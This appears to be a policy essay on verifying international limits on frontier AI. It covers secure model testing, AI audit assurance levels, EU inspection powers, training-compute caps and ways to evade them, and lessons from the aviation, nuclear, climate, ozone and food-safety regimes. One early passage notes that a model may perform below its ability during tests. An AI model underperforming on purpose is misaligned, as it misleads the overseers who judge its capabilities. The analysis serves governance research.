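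During a test, the developer does not want inspectors to copy the model's weights, and inspectors do not want the developer to train the model on their questions. A chip feature called confidential computing is meant to solve this by running only a program that both sides have approved and releasing only the agreed result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. Scher and Thiergart estimated that reliable versions were one to four years away and doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a capable state. Until then, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff and watch them run the tests, which is simpler but exposes more confidential information.

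Even a perfectly secure test can underestimate what a model can do. The testers may not know how to bring out its full ability, or the model may perform below it, and better chips will not solve either problem.

### Auditing a developer's practices

Companies already let outsiders see confidential records when they have their accounts audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits of AI safety and security. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally, and would report how confident they were in their conclusions using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

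| Level | Time | Access | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, full safety documents, interviews across the company | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
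| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, any process or decision | The most sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice visits by several independent teams | Very little, if it works as designed | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the upper three levels depended on investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

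The levels differ greatly. At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but the auditor has mostly taken the company's word for everything else. Such an audit could completely miss a highly capable internal model like the one behind OpenAI's incident in the summer of 2026. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

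A domestic regulator can often accept that assumption because a company that lies to it risks prosecution, but rival governments cannot. Only AAL-4 is meant to give what the paper calls "treaty-grade" confirmation, so the audits available today are three levels below what an international agreement would need. The timetable for closing the gap deserves some scepticism, because several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

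Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors could review slow-changing matters such as management periodically, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.

### What the law already allows

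The European Union probably has the strongest existing power to inspect frontier models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it, or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. If a developer refuses, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

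This covers the second of the three checks well and the third in part. It is much weaker on computing power. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent way to check them. The AI Act also mainly concerns models companies place on the EU market, so it is less clear what the AI Office could demand to see of a model a company keeps for its own use.

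Governments elsewhere have narrower powers. Britain's institute tests models before release only with the developer's agreement. California requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report incidents. It can fine them up to $1 million for violations, including false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The fines give companies a reason to tell the truth, but the law does not provide for inspectors to check what they say.

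### A cap on one training run

Suppose states agree to cap any single training run at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than this pose a systemic risk. Koopmanschap and Barten found four published proposals with strict caps, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Inspectors would first have to work out how fast a violator could reach the cap. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half the rated speed of NVIDIA's widely used H100, then:

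time to reach the cap = cap ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

| Cap | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 231 days | 23 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.3 years | 231 days |

These times serve the same purpose as the IAEA's estimates of how long a state needs to turn plutonium into a bomb. With a cap of 10²⁵ and a site of 100,000 chips, monthly visits would be far too infrequent. Even the full-day power test would leave little more than a day to ask questions, visit the site and stop the run. Newer chips are faster, which shortens all the times in the table.

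| What inspectors need to establish | Evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites could break the cap | Declarations, chip registry, visits | When the agreement starts and whenever chips arrive or leave |
| Whether a site is training a model | Power or network readings | Continuously, with an assessment at least once a day |
| How much computing the run has used | Chip-hours, records, re-run samples | A running total |
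| Whether other sites exist | Satellite images, chip tracing, whistleblowers, intelligence | Continuously |

Smaller training runs would remain legal, so a sign of training would not be evidence of a breach. Inspectors would have to measure how much computing each run used. A site with 20,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the operator can show that 70% of the chips' time went to permitted work, the unexplained 30% amounts to 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the cap. After a second month with the same unexplained share, the unexplained total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵, and the operator could no longer rule out a breach. Inspectors would therefore need to keep a running total from month to month.

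The agreement would also have to define how to count the operations in a training run. Chips sometimes repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might take 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. States would have to decide which figure to use and whether further training of an old model belongs to the original run.

Undeclared sites are the hardest part of inspection. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. This threshold comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But if the threshold is roughly right, a high cap is much easier to verify than a low one. A hidden site at the threshold could break a cap of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three weeks, but would need more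 than six years to break a cap of 10²⁷.

Violators might also spread a training run over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware to exceed a cap this way would cost about $1.6 million at 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million at 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion at 10²⁶. Rahman recommends countering this with chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, forensic accounting and stricter registration rules.

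Unfortunately, states would probably have to keep lowering the cap to keep out the same dangerous models, because developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot hold back a particular capability forever. It could, however, give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

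### From uranium to chips

Chips resemble nuclear material in being physical, expensive and hard to make. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could watch these few suppliers much as the IAEA watches enrichment plants.

The random sampling that nuclear inspectors use would work for chips too, but detecting small losses requires many checks. If one chip in a hundred were missing, inspectors would have to check about 230 to have a 90% chance of noticing. Ansari also borrows the IAEA's standard that tampering with equipment should leave evidence even if nobody can prevent it.

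Inspectors learn much less from the location of a chip than from the location of plutonium. A state that diverts plutonium has to take it from somewhere, and the accounts may show a loss. A chip can be used in a forbidden training run without leaving its rack, then go back to being used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need to know what a chip was used for as well as where it is. Chips also leave no radioactive dust for inspectors to detect. Scher and Thiergart want governments to track chips as seriously as nuclear material, partly because missing chips would be so hard to find.

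The analogy with nuclear material accounting fails for finished models. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the owner's stock 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find and the owner may never notice. Uranium also has to go through a long industrial process before it can be used in a weapon, whereas stolen weights work on any suitable hardware. Inspectors can weigh uranium without being able to take it away, but inspectors with full access to a model could leave with a copy.

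Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a few heavily guarded data centres and monitoring everything that leaves. The weights could then be monitored somewhat like nuclear material in a storeroom, but only if they had not already been leaked or published. An agreement modelled on nuclear safeguards could therefore limit who trains frontier models, but it would be a poor way to control who has copies of them.

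### Who should do the inspecting

American and Chinese developers would not want each other's inspectors near their models. One answer is to recruit inspectors from countries that have no frontier developer, since they would have no company at home to help with stolen methods. Their countries also bear the risks of frontier AI without earning much of the profit, so they have good reason to report a violation. Scher and Thiergart raise the similar possibility of neutral inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home country.

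One objection to using inspectors from these countries is that few people there know how to examine a frontier model. Training could fix that over several years, and counting chips or reading meters does not take an expert in machine learning. A more serious problem is that the inspectors may not be neutral. Many of these countries depend on the United States or China for chips, trade or defence, and either power could put pressure on their citizens. A country that cannot train a frontier model may also have the most to gain from a stolen one, since using a model takes far less money and skill than creating it.

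The argument is still persuasive for interviews, site visits and judgements about whether an explanation is credible, because a rival's inspector would have an obvious motive to find fault. For inspections that involve model weights or code, relying on anyone's nationality would be unwise. Both sides would be safer with equipment that each had examined beforehand and that released only the agreed result.

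## What happens when functions are combined and when they are divided

Inspectors need rules to inspect against, and the organisation that sends them could also write those rules, as ICAO and the IAEA do. The regimes for climate, ozone and food safety divide the work among several bodies. In food safety, an expert committee called JECFA judges the risks, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, made up of governments, votes on the standards.

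| Regime | Who assesses the science | Who sets the rules | Who checks states | Who imposes consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO's expert panels, while drafting | ICAO's Council | ICAO's auditors | Mainly the United States and the EU |
| Nuclear energy | IAEA expert committees and a separate UN committee on radiation | IAEA, for safety | IAEA inspectors, for diversion to weapons | IAEA Board and UN Security Council |
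| Climate | IPCC | Treaty parties, using IPCC methods | Expert review teams | A committee that cannot punish |
| Ozone | Three assessment panels | Treaty parties | A committee of ten parties, using states' own data | Treaty parties |
| Food safety | JECFA | Codex Alimentarius Commission | No international body | Importing countries and, in disputes, the World Trade Organization (WTO) |

### ICAO audits states against its own standards

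For about half a century, ICAO wrote standards for the national regulators that license airlines and inspect aircraft, but did not regularly check whether the regulators applied them. It launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after a rise in air accidents. In 2005 it extended the audits to every annex with safety rules, and then carried out about 40 audits a year until 2010. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 members.

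The auditors judge how well a state supervises aviation and do not grade its airlines. They look for eight "critical elements": an aviation law, detailed regulations, a regulator with clear duties, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance, and a way to fix the problems that surveillance finds. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains that the auditors worked from 790 questions in 2022–2024. A state's score, called its effective implementation, is the share of questions that it answers satisfactorily:

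effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions applied to a state and auditors accepted 480 answers, the state would score 68.6%, close to the world average of 68.67% at the end of 2024. Auditors record a failure whenever they cannot get enough evidence of compliance, so the burden of proof is on the state, much as it is under nuclear safeguards. All questions count equally, so an outdated procedure can lower a state's score as much as a shortage of inspectors. To correct for this, ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

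| Element | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

These averages show that states are much better at passing laws than at acting on them. Their ability to resolve known problems has hardly improved in ten years.

National aviation chiefs agreed in 2006 to make the results of ICAO's safety audits public, and Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported that publishing summaries would become compulsory in March 2008. Anyone can now compare countries' scores in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. Governments care about these results. Deneys (2026), a South African law firm, reported that the country's preliminary score of 95.12% put it eighth in the world. When an ICAO audit of the FAA, the American regulator,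 produced no urgent warnings, The Air Current called the result a win for an agency under heavy criticism at home.

An urgent warning, or "significant safety concern", means a state's supervision is poor enough to put flights at immediate risk, though it does not prove that any particular airline is unsafe. At the end of 2024, nine were unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO (2025)). Russia's inclusion is some evidence that the auditors do not spare large countries.

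ICAO runs a separate programme that audits security against terrorism and sabotage, and it keeps the results confidential because they could help an attacker. An AI inspectorate would need a similar division so that it could publish a finding that a company keeps poor records without revealing how to steal the company's model.

The main benefit of combining standard setting and inspection is that the people who write the standards can learn how states apply them. For example, ICAO adopted rules on fatigue among air traffic controllers in 2016, and they became applicable in 2020. Audits have since found that only 52% of states have set limits on working hours and 30% can show that they monitor them. The audits also found that more than 60% of audited states now have an effective system for reporting how their rules differ from ICAO's, a slight improvement on the previous three-year period.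 But 80% still struggle to publish the significant differences in the official handbook for pilots. ICAO lists the complexity and wording of its own standards among the reasons.

Inside ICAO, the Air Navigation Bureau supports the technical work on standards, and one of its branches runs the audits. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2025) names independence as one of the audit programme's principles, but the auditors' questions come from ICAO's own rules and guidance. An audit can show that a state fails to follow a standard, but it is little help in judging whether the standard is strict enough, so a regulator could get a perfect score for applying a weak rule.

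The programme's more obvious problem is a lack of capacity. ICAO carried out 15 audits in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025). At that rate, visiting every member once would take about 13 years. The long cycle is less worrying because ICAO chooses states partly by risk, but some published scores will be old. ICAO relies on governments to lend auditors and, increasingly, on voluntary contributions.

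States can also delay ICAO audits. They had ten safety audit activities postponed in 2022–2024, and asked to postpone about 30% of security audits. ICAO now wants at least 120 days' notice of a postponement. If a state keeps delaying, ICAO can demand information and eventually issue a significant safety concern. This is a good rule because delay would otherwise most benefit the states with the most to hide.

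### The penalties come from countries with large markets

ICAO cannot ground an airline, and a state with a very low score remains a member. The serious consequences come from the United States and the EU, which can restrict access to their airports.

The United States began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, seven years before ICAO's programme, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2022). The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* uses ICAO's standards and the same eight elements. It places countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2. The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight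 codes (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*). Mexico returned to Category 1 in September 2023 (AviTrader, 2023).

The EU goes further and bans airlines. The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026) counted 154 banned airlines in June 2026, 126 of them listed because of poor oversight by the authorities in 16 countries. An airline can therefore lose access to Europe because its government has too few competent inspectors. This is harsh on a well-run airline, but it gives the airline a strong reason to press its government for a better regulator.

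The EU takes ICAO's audits into account but also collects its own evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025) describes a visit to Armenia, whose airlines the EU had banned in 2020. In September 2025, European experts spent five days examining the Armenian regulator and two airlines. They found, among other things, that officials had certified a helicopter company using a checklist for aeroplanes. At a hearing that November, Armenia said it had dealt with 31 of the experts' 58 observations. The European Commission could not confirm this from the evidence and kept the ban.

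The EU banned Kyrgyzstan's airlines for almost 20 years, from October 2006 to June 2026, and lifted the ban after oversight improved (European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026)).

Leaving the penalties to others probably makes ICAO's audits easier to accept, because a government that lets the auditors in does not risk an immediate ban by ICAO. It also gives ICAO's findings more force than ICAO could give them itself. The disadvantage is that the countries imposing the restrictions have airlines that compete with the ones they restrict. In a survey that the Commission published with the June 2026 list, 75% of Europeans trusted the EU to update it without political or economic influence. The survey did not include Armenians, and it measures the list's reputation in Europe rather than how the EU makes its decisions.

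Regulators also have to satisfy several sets of assessors who ask similar questions. ICAO held meetings in 2022 and 2023 on a shared system for exchanging findings. Participants raised legal and technical objections, and ICAO settled for continuing to exchange information with each partner separately.

### The IAEA promotes, advises and inspects

The IAEA combines functions that are harder to reconcile. Its statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, but also to set safety standards and ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose.

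| Function | Department mainly responsible | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting nuclear power and other uses | Nuclear Energy; Nuclear Sciences and Applications; Technical Cooperation | No, states ask for help |
| Safety standards and reviews | Nuclear Safety and Security | Only for the IAEA's own work and projects it assists, unless a state adopts them in law |
| Safeguards | Safeguards | Yes, under each state's agreement |

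A separate deputy director general runs each department, and their funding is partly separate too. Most funding for safeguards comes from members' compulsory contributions, while technical cooperation depends mainly on a voluntary fund. But all the deputies answer to one Director General, and the same Board of Governors oversees promotion, safety and safeguards.

A state with a safeguards agreement has to let IAEA inspectors count its plutonium, but it can usually decline a review of whether its reactors are safe. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Director General Yukiya Amano proposed that the IAEA review the safety of one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. That September, governments agreed to an action plan that only encouraged states to volunteer for reviews. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is binding on its parties, but under it they review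 one another's reports, and the IAEA does not inspect their plants.

Critics say that an agency that wants nuclear energy to spread has a motive to play down its dangers. Governments have accepted this argument for their own regulators. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. At the time of the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted the industry, and Japan replaced it with an independent one in 2012. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to separate regulation from promotion. The IAEA, which provides the convention's secretariat, does not apply this separation to its own structure.

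Critics also worry that the assistance helps states develop nuclear weapons. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the IAEA had given about $55 million in technical help to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria between 1997 and 2007. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that states that received IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This does not prove that the help caused the pursuit, because a government that already wants a weapon has good reason to ask for this kind of help. Much of the IAEA's other assistance is for uses such as cancer treatment and pest control, which raise far less concern.

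The main argument for having the IAEA provide technical assistance as well as inspect is that states would not have accepted inspection without something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let states that gave up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Help with radiotherapy may be the most useful thing a poor country with no reactors gets from the IAEA. Providing assistance can also give the agency some leverage. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the IAEA's Board suspended 22 of the agency's 55 technical projects there.

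The reply convincingly explains why states joined, but it does not show that one organisation has to do both jobs. A separate development agency could have provided the radiotherapy on the condition that states accept inspection. The public record offers little support for the fear that promotion softens the inspectors' findings. The agency's worst failure, in Iraq before 1991, came mainly from its narrow rights of access. Its inspectors have also reported Iran's violations for two decades, although the agency has helped Iran.

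The danger is more likely to lie in judgements that the Director General makes alone. The IAEA advised Saudi Arabia on preparing for nuclear power in 2018, and its Director General, Rafael Grossi, has since called the inspection terms of the country's planned deal with the United States very satisfactory. He may be right, but an official with no duty to promote nuclear energy could have given that opinion with more authority.

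### Climate reporting divides the work three ways

The climate regime separates the people who write methods from the governments that make them obligatory and the experts who review the results. An IPCC task force writes guidelines for national inventories, the accounts of how much greenhouse gas each country emits. The basic method is a multiplication:

emissions = activity × emission factor

A country that burns 1,000 terajoules of natural gas, at 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, reports 56,100 tonnes. The guidelines offer three tiers of detail. At Tier 1 a country can use default factors from the IPCC. Higher tiers need national measurements or detailed models, which are more accurate but take more skill and money. A country with few statisticians can therefore start with the same method as a rich one.

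The IPCC's guidelines have no legal force by themselves. The task force finished the current main set in 2006, and in 2013 the parties to the UN climate convention decided that developed countries had to use it from 2015. In 2018 the parties to the Paris Agreement extended this requirement to all countries for the reports first due by the end of 2024, with some flexibility for developing countries that need it. The IPCC updated parts of the guidelines in 2019, but the parties made the update optional.

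This division lets scientists improve a method without having to decide what burden it will place on any particular government. It also causes delay. Nine years passed between the 2006 guidelines and their compulsory use by developed countries. Some of that time was useful, because a government that changes its method has to recalculate its emissions for earlier years. Otherwise, an apparent fall in emissions may only reflect the new method.

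The climate secretariat then puts together teams of experts to review the reports. Governments nominate the experts, who serve in a personal capacity and cannot review their own country. They can question a country's data, check whether it followed the guidelines and recommend improvements, but they cannot judge whether its climate target is ambitious enough. The Paris Agreement requires the process to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", and the committee that deals with compliance cannot impose penalties either.

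The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for developed countries, had one group make technical findings and another decide on penalties. A review team that visited Greece in 2007 doubted that the country had a reliable system for producing its greenhouse gas inventory. In April 2008 the protocol's enforcement branch suspended Greece from international emissions trading. It restored the country's rights that November, after Greece had improved the system.

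The same arrangement did little against governments that were prepared to leave. Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Governments later gave up most of the enforcement in the Paris Agreement. In exchange, almost every country joined and agreed to report, including China and India, which had no targets under Kyoto.

Reviewers in both systems start from what governments report. They can notice that a country has used the wrong emission factor for its gas, but they have no right to search an oil field for leaks.

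### Ozone protection lets the rules follow the science

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Three panels advise the parties at least every four years. One covers the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third technology and economics. The third panel includes experts from industry, who can say whether a substitute works and when it will be available.

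The parties then decide whether to tighten the controls. For a chemical already under the protocol, they can make an "adjustment" to the timetable. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, but they have always agreed by consensus. An adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notification, without ratification or a right to opt out. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

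The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence of ozone damage mounted and substitutes improved, the parties agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 to end it by 1996. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of replacement chemicals, by ten years. The scientists did not need the power to make rules, because the parties had a quick way to act on the scientists' findings.

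Under the Montreal Protocol, an Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each of five regions, compares the production and consumption figures that states report with their obligations. When a state falls short, the committee recommends a response for the full meeting of the parties to consider, usually a plan for complying and help to carry it out. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs. The parties restricted its CFC exports while international donors paid to close factories, and Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000. A separate fund pays developing countries' compliance costs, so a government that reports a problem may receive money as well as criticism.

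In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. The finding exposed the system's weakness, because the committee could not have seen the rise in the figures that governments sent it. Another team used air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. China took action against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

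Scientific measurement had done part of an inspector's job. The researchers did not need China's permission to sample air that had blown across the sea, and because they had no power to penalise China, there was less reason to suspect their motives. The case strongly supports keeping independent measurement alongside official reports, but it is a weaker argument for doing without inspectors, because the illegal production went on for several years before anyone published evidence of it.

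### Food standards and the ractopamine vote

Food safety has the clearest separation between judging a risk and deciding how much of it to accept. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) is a group of independent scientists convened by the UN's food and health agencies. It estimates how much of a substance people can safely eat. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, whose members are governments, decides whether to turn the committee's advice into an international standard.

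A dispute over ractopamine, a drug farmers feed to pigs and cattle to produce leaner meat, tested this arrangement. Meat exporters such as the United States and Brazil allowed the drug, while the EU and China did not. JECFA proposed maximum residue limits, which cap how much of the drug can remain in meat, and countries disagreed over whether Codex should adopt them.

The committee set the acceptable daily intake at up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for a person weighing 60 kg. The proposed limit for muscle was 10 micrograms per kilogram, so that person would have to eat 6 kg of meat at the limit every day to reach the acceptable intake, not counting the drug's breakdown products. The limits for liver and kidney were higher, which mattered more in countries where people eat a lot of organ meat.

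JECFA assessed ractopamine in 2004 and 2006. The proposal reached the last of Codex's eight steps in 2008 and stayed there, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012). FAO records that China submitted new data on residues in pig tissues and that the Commission asked JECFA in 2009 to review them. JECFA reviewed the data in 2010 and kept its limits unchanged.

Governments still could not agree. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) notes that such a deadlock was unusual, because Codex adopts dozens of standards a year by consensus. It also reports that in 2011 members agreed by 64 votes to 54 to vote in secret, then decided by 68 to 59 not to vote on the limits.

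The following July, in Rome, the Commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions (WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*). Codex had 185 members at the time, so only about 37% of them voted for a standard meant for the whole world.

In USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the American delegation listed the vote among actions that "affirmed the importance of science". But according to the pig-industry website 3tres3 (2012), EU ministers regretted that such a slim majority had replaced consensus, which they called a fundamental principle of the organisation.

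Both sides had a commercial stake in the vote. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called it a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada, because a Codex limit makes it easier to challenge other countries' bans. Codex standards are voluntary, but the Council of the European Union pointed out that under WTO agreements since the 1990s, national measures based on them are presumed to comply with trade rules. A country that wants a stricter rule may have to justify it with scientific evidence. The EU had already experienced this with growth hormones in beef. Codex adopted limits for them in 1995 by 33 votes to 29, and in 1998 the United States and Canada won a WTO case against the EU's ban on hormone-treated meat.

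The American government argued that the EU's position contradicted independent safety assessments (American Institute in Taiwan's *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012)). This was only partly fair, because the EU's own food safety authority had objected in 2009 that the human study behind the intake limit involved just six men, too few to show that ractopamine was safe for the heart. But the EU also objected for reasons that JECFA could not settle, such as animal welfare and what consumers wanted.

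Separating assessment from standard setting protected the scientific advice well. The dispute lasted years and a great deal of trade depended on it, but governments could not edit JECFA's report as they can edit an IPCC summary. Anyone can see that the assessment supported the limits and that almost half of the votes, excluding abstentions, went against them. If governments and scientists had had to agree on one text, it would probably have been vaguer about both the science and the governments' disagreement.

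But separation did not produce a standard that all states accepted. The vote ended the deadlock in Codex, but the EU, China and Russia kept their bans, and Codex has no inspectors or penalties of its own to make them import the meat. The vote also did not settle how Codex should handle similar drugs. At the same 2012 session, Codex asked JECFA to evaluate a related drug, zilpaterol, and it adopted limits for that drug in 2023, again after a vote.

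### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Five regimes are far too few to show that combining functions is better or worse than dividing them. They also differ in ways that could matter more than how they are organised. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and they found substitutes they could sell, whereas almost every economy depends on fossil fuels. If the ozone and climate regimes had exchanged their rules in 1990, the ozone layer might still have recovered and greenhouse gas emissions might still have risen.

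Nobody has run a controlled comparison, for example between a nuclear agency that promotes nuclear power and one that does not. The closest substitute is to compare one organisation before and after a change, as ICAO does for its audits. It took the lowest rate of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1999, applied it to the traffic of later years, and found that the actual number of accidents was well below this projection. But the United States had been restricting flights from poorly supervised countries since 1992, and aircraft and navigation equipment also improved. ICAO mentions better technology as a contributing factor.

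Changes in individual states' scores are not much clearer. ICAO compared successive audits and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. Audits may have helped the states that improved, but it is hard to tell how much without comparing them with similar states that were not audited. ICAO chooses which states to visit partly by risk, so those it does not visit are likely to be different from the start.

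The labels "combined" and "divided" are imprecise. ICAO combines standards with audits but leaves penalties to others. In the ozone regime, which looks divided, the same meeting of governments sets the controls and decides what to do about violations. In all five regimes, the people who examine the evidence leave any penalty to others. This may be why states let them see as much as they do, but we cannot check, because none of the five has inspectors who can also impose penalties.

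## One AI body or several

Existing regimes do not settle how governments should organise an AI body, so the argument has to start from what each function needs.

| | Scientific assessment | Standard setting | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Published research, plus whatever developers agree to share | Knowledge of which tests work and what they cost, but no right to enter anywhere | A right to see models, records, staff and sites, even when the owner objects |
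| Independence | Governments and companies have no control over the text | Affected parties take part, but none of them controls the result | Neither the inspected party nor its rivals influence the finding |
| Decision rule | The authors decide, and print the disagreements they cannot resolve | Governments vote or appointed experts decide, and states may be able to opt out | Inspectors report what they found, and somebody else decides on consequences |
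| Speed | A report every year, with short updates in between | Months for an urgent rule, longer if someone first has to build new equipment | Before a model's release, or before a violator could finish a forbidden training run |

### Where the functions get in each other's way

If one organisation did all three jobs, its promises of confidentiality to developers could conflict with its scientific reporting. Its inspectors might learn in confidence that a developer's unreleased model helps novices with laboratory work far more than any public model does. Meanwhile, their colleagues might be finishing an annual scientific report that describes the evidence on this point as inconclusive. Using the inspectors' result in the report would give the developer good reason to resist the next inspection, but leaving it out would mean publishing a judgement that the organisation knows to be out of date.

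A common compromise is to publish totals without names. This works well when there are many parties. A regulator can report that 40 of 2,000 hospitals failed an inspection without identifying any of them. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so if a report stated that one developer's model had crossed a threshold, journalists would try to guess which one, and they might well be right. An assessor outside the inspectorate avoids this dilemma, but it may call evidence inconclusive when inspectors have information that would settle the question.

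Another problem is that when one council votes on both rules and findings, a delegation can offer its support on a rule in return for leniency on a finding. Governments can reasonably trade a stricter limit for a later deadline, since a rule is a decision about how much risk to accept, but they should not bargain over facts. If a model succeeds at 30% of a set of dangerous tasks and the limit is 20%, governments may raise the limit to 35%, but they may not decide that the model scored 19%. The organisation can reduce the risk of such deals by leaving findings to its staff, as the IAEA largely does, although the staff answer to a director who may need governments' votes to be reappointed.

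A body that wrote a rule is also a poor judge of whether the rule works. Suppose a standard requires certain tests and every developer passes them, but serious incidents keep increasing. Inspectors who work from the standard's checklist will find full compliance, and the people who chose the tests have a reason to blame something else. ICAO's audits have this limitation. In the ozone regime, independent measurements of the air revealed emissions that official figures had missed.

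Finally, a combined body would have one budget and one membership, so a dispute about one function could stop the others. In October 2026 the IPCC failed to agree a budget because governments disagreed about its timetable. If inspectors had depended on the same budget, a dispute about publication dates could have stopped inspections. A government angry about an inspection might also leave the organisation, and its scientists and standard setters would probably leave too.

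### What a combined body would gain

Few people could do these jobs. Judging research on a dangerous capability, designing a test for it and running that test on a developer's premises take similar skills, and AI companies compete for the same people. Three organisations would each have to recruit their own team, while a single organisation could move staff between jobs, for example by having inspectors help revise standards when no major release is due.

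Inspection also produces evidence that standard setters need. An inspector may notice that developers pass a test because their models were trained on the questions, or that two laboratories read the same requirement differently. If the inspector's own organization also wrote the standard, it could fix both faults quickly. ICAO's audits give its standard setters this kind of feedback.

A single body would also save money and effort. Inspectors need a secure place to test models, and standard setters need somewhere to try out new tests, so they could share one expensive facility. Developers would not have to answer the same questions from several organisations. Small states might benefit most, because a government that struggles to send one delegate to a climate meeting will not be able to send delegates to three AI bodies.

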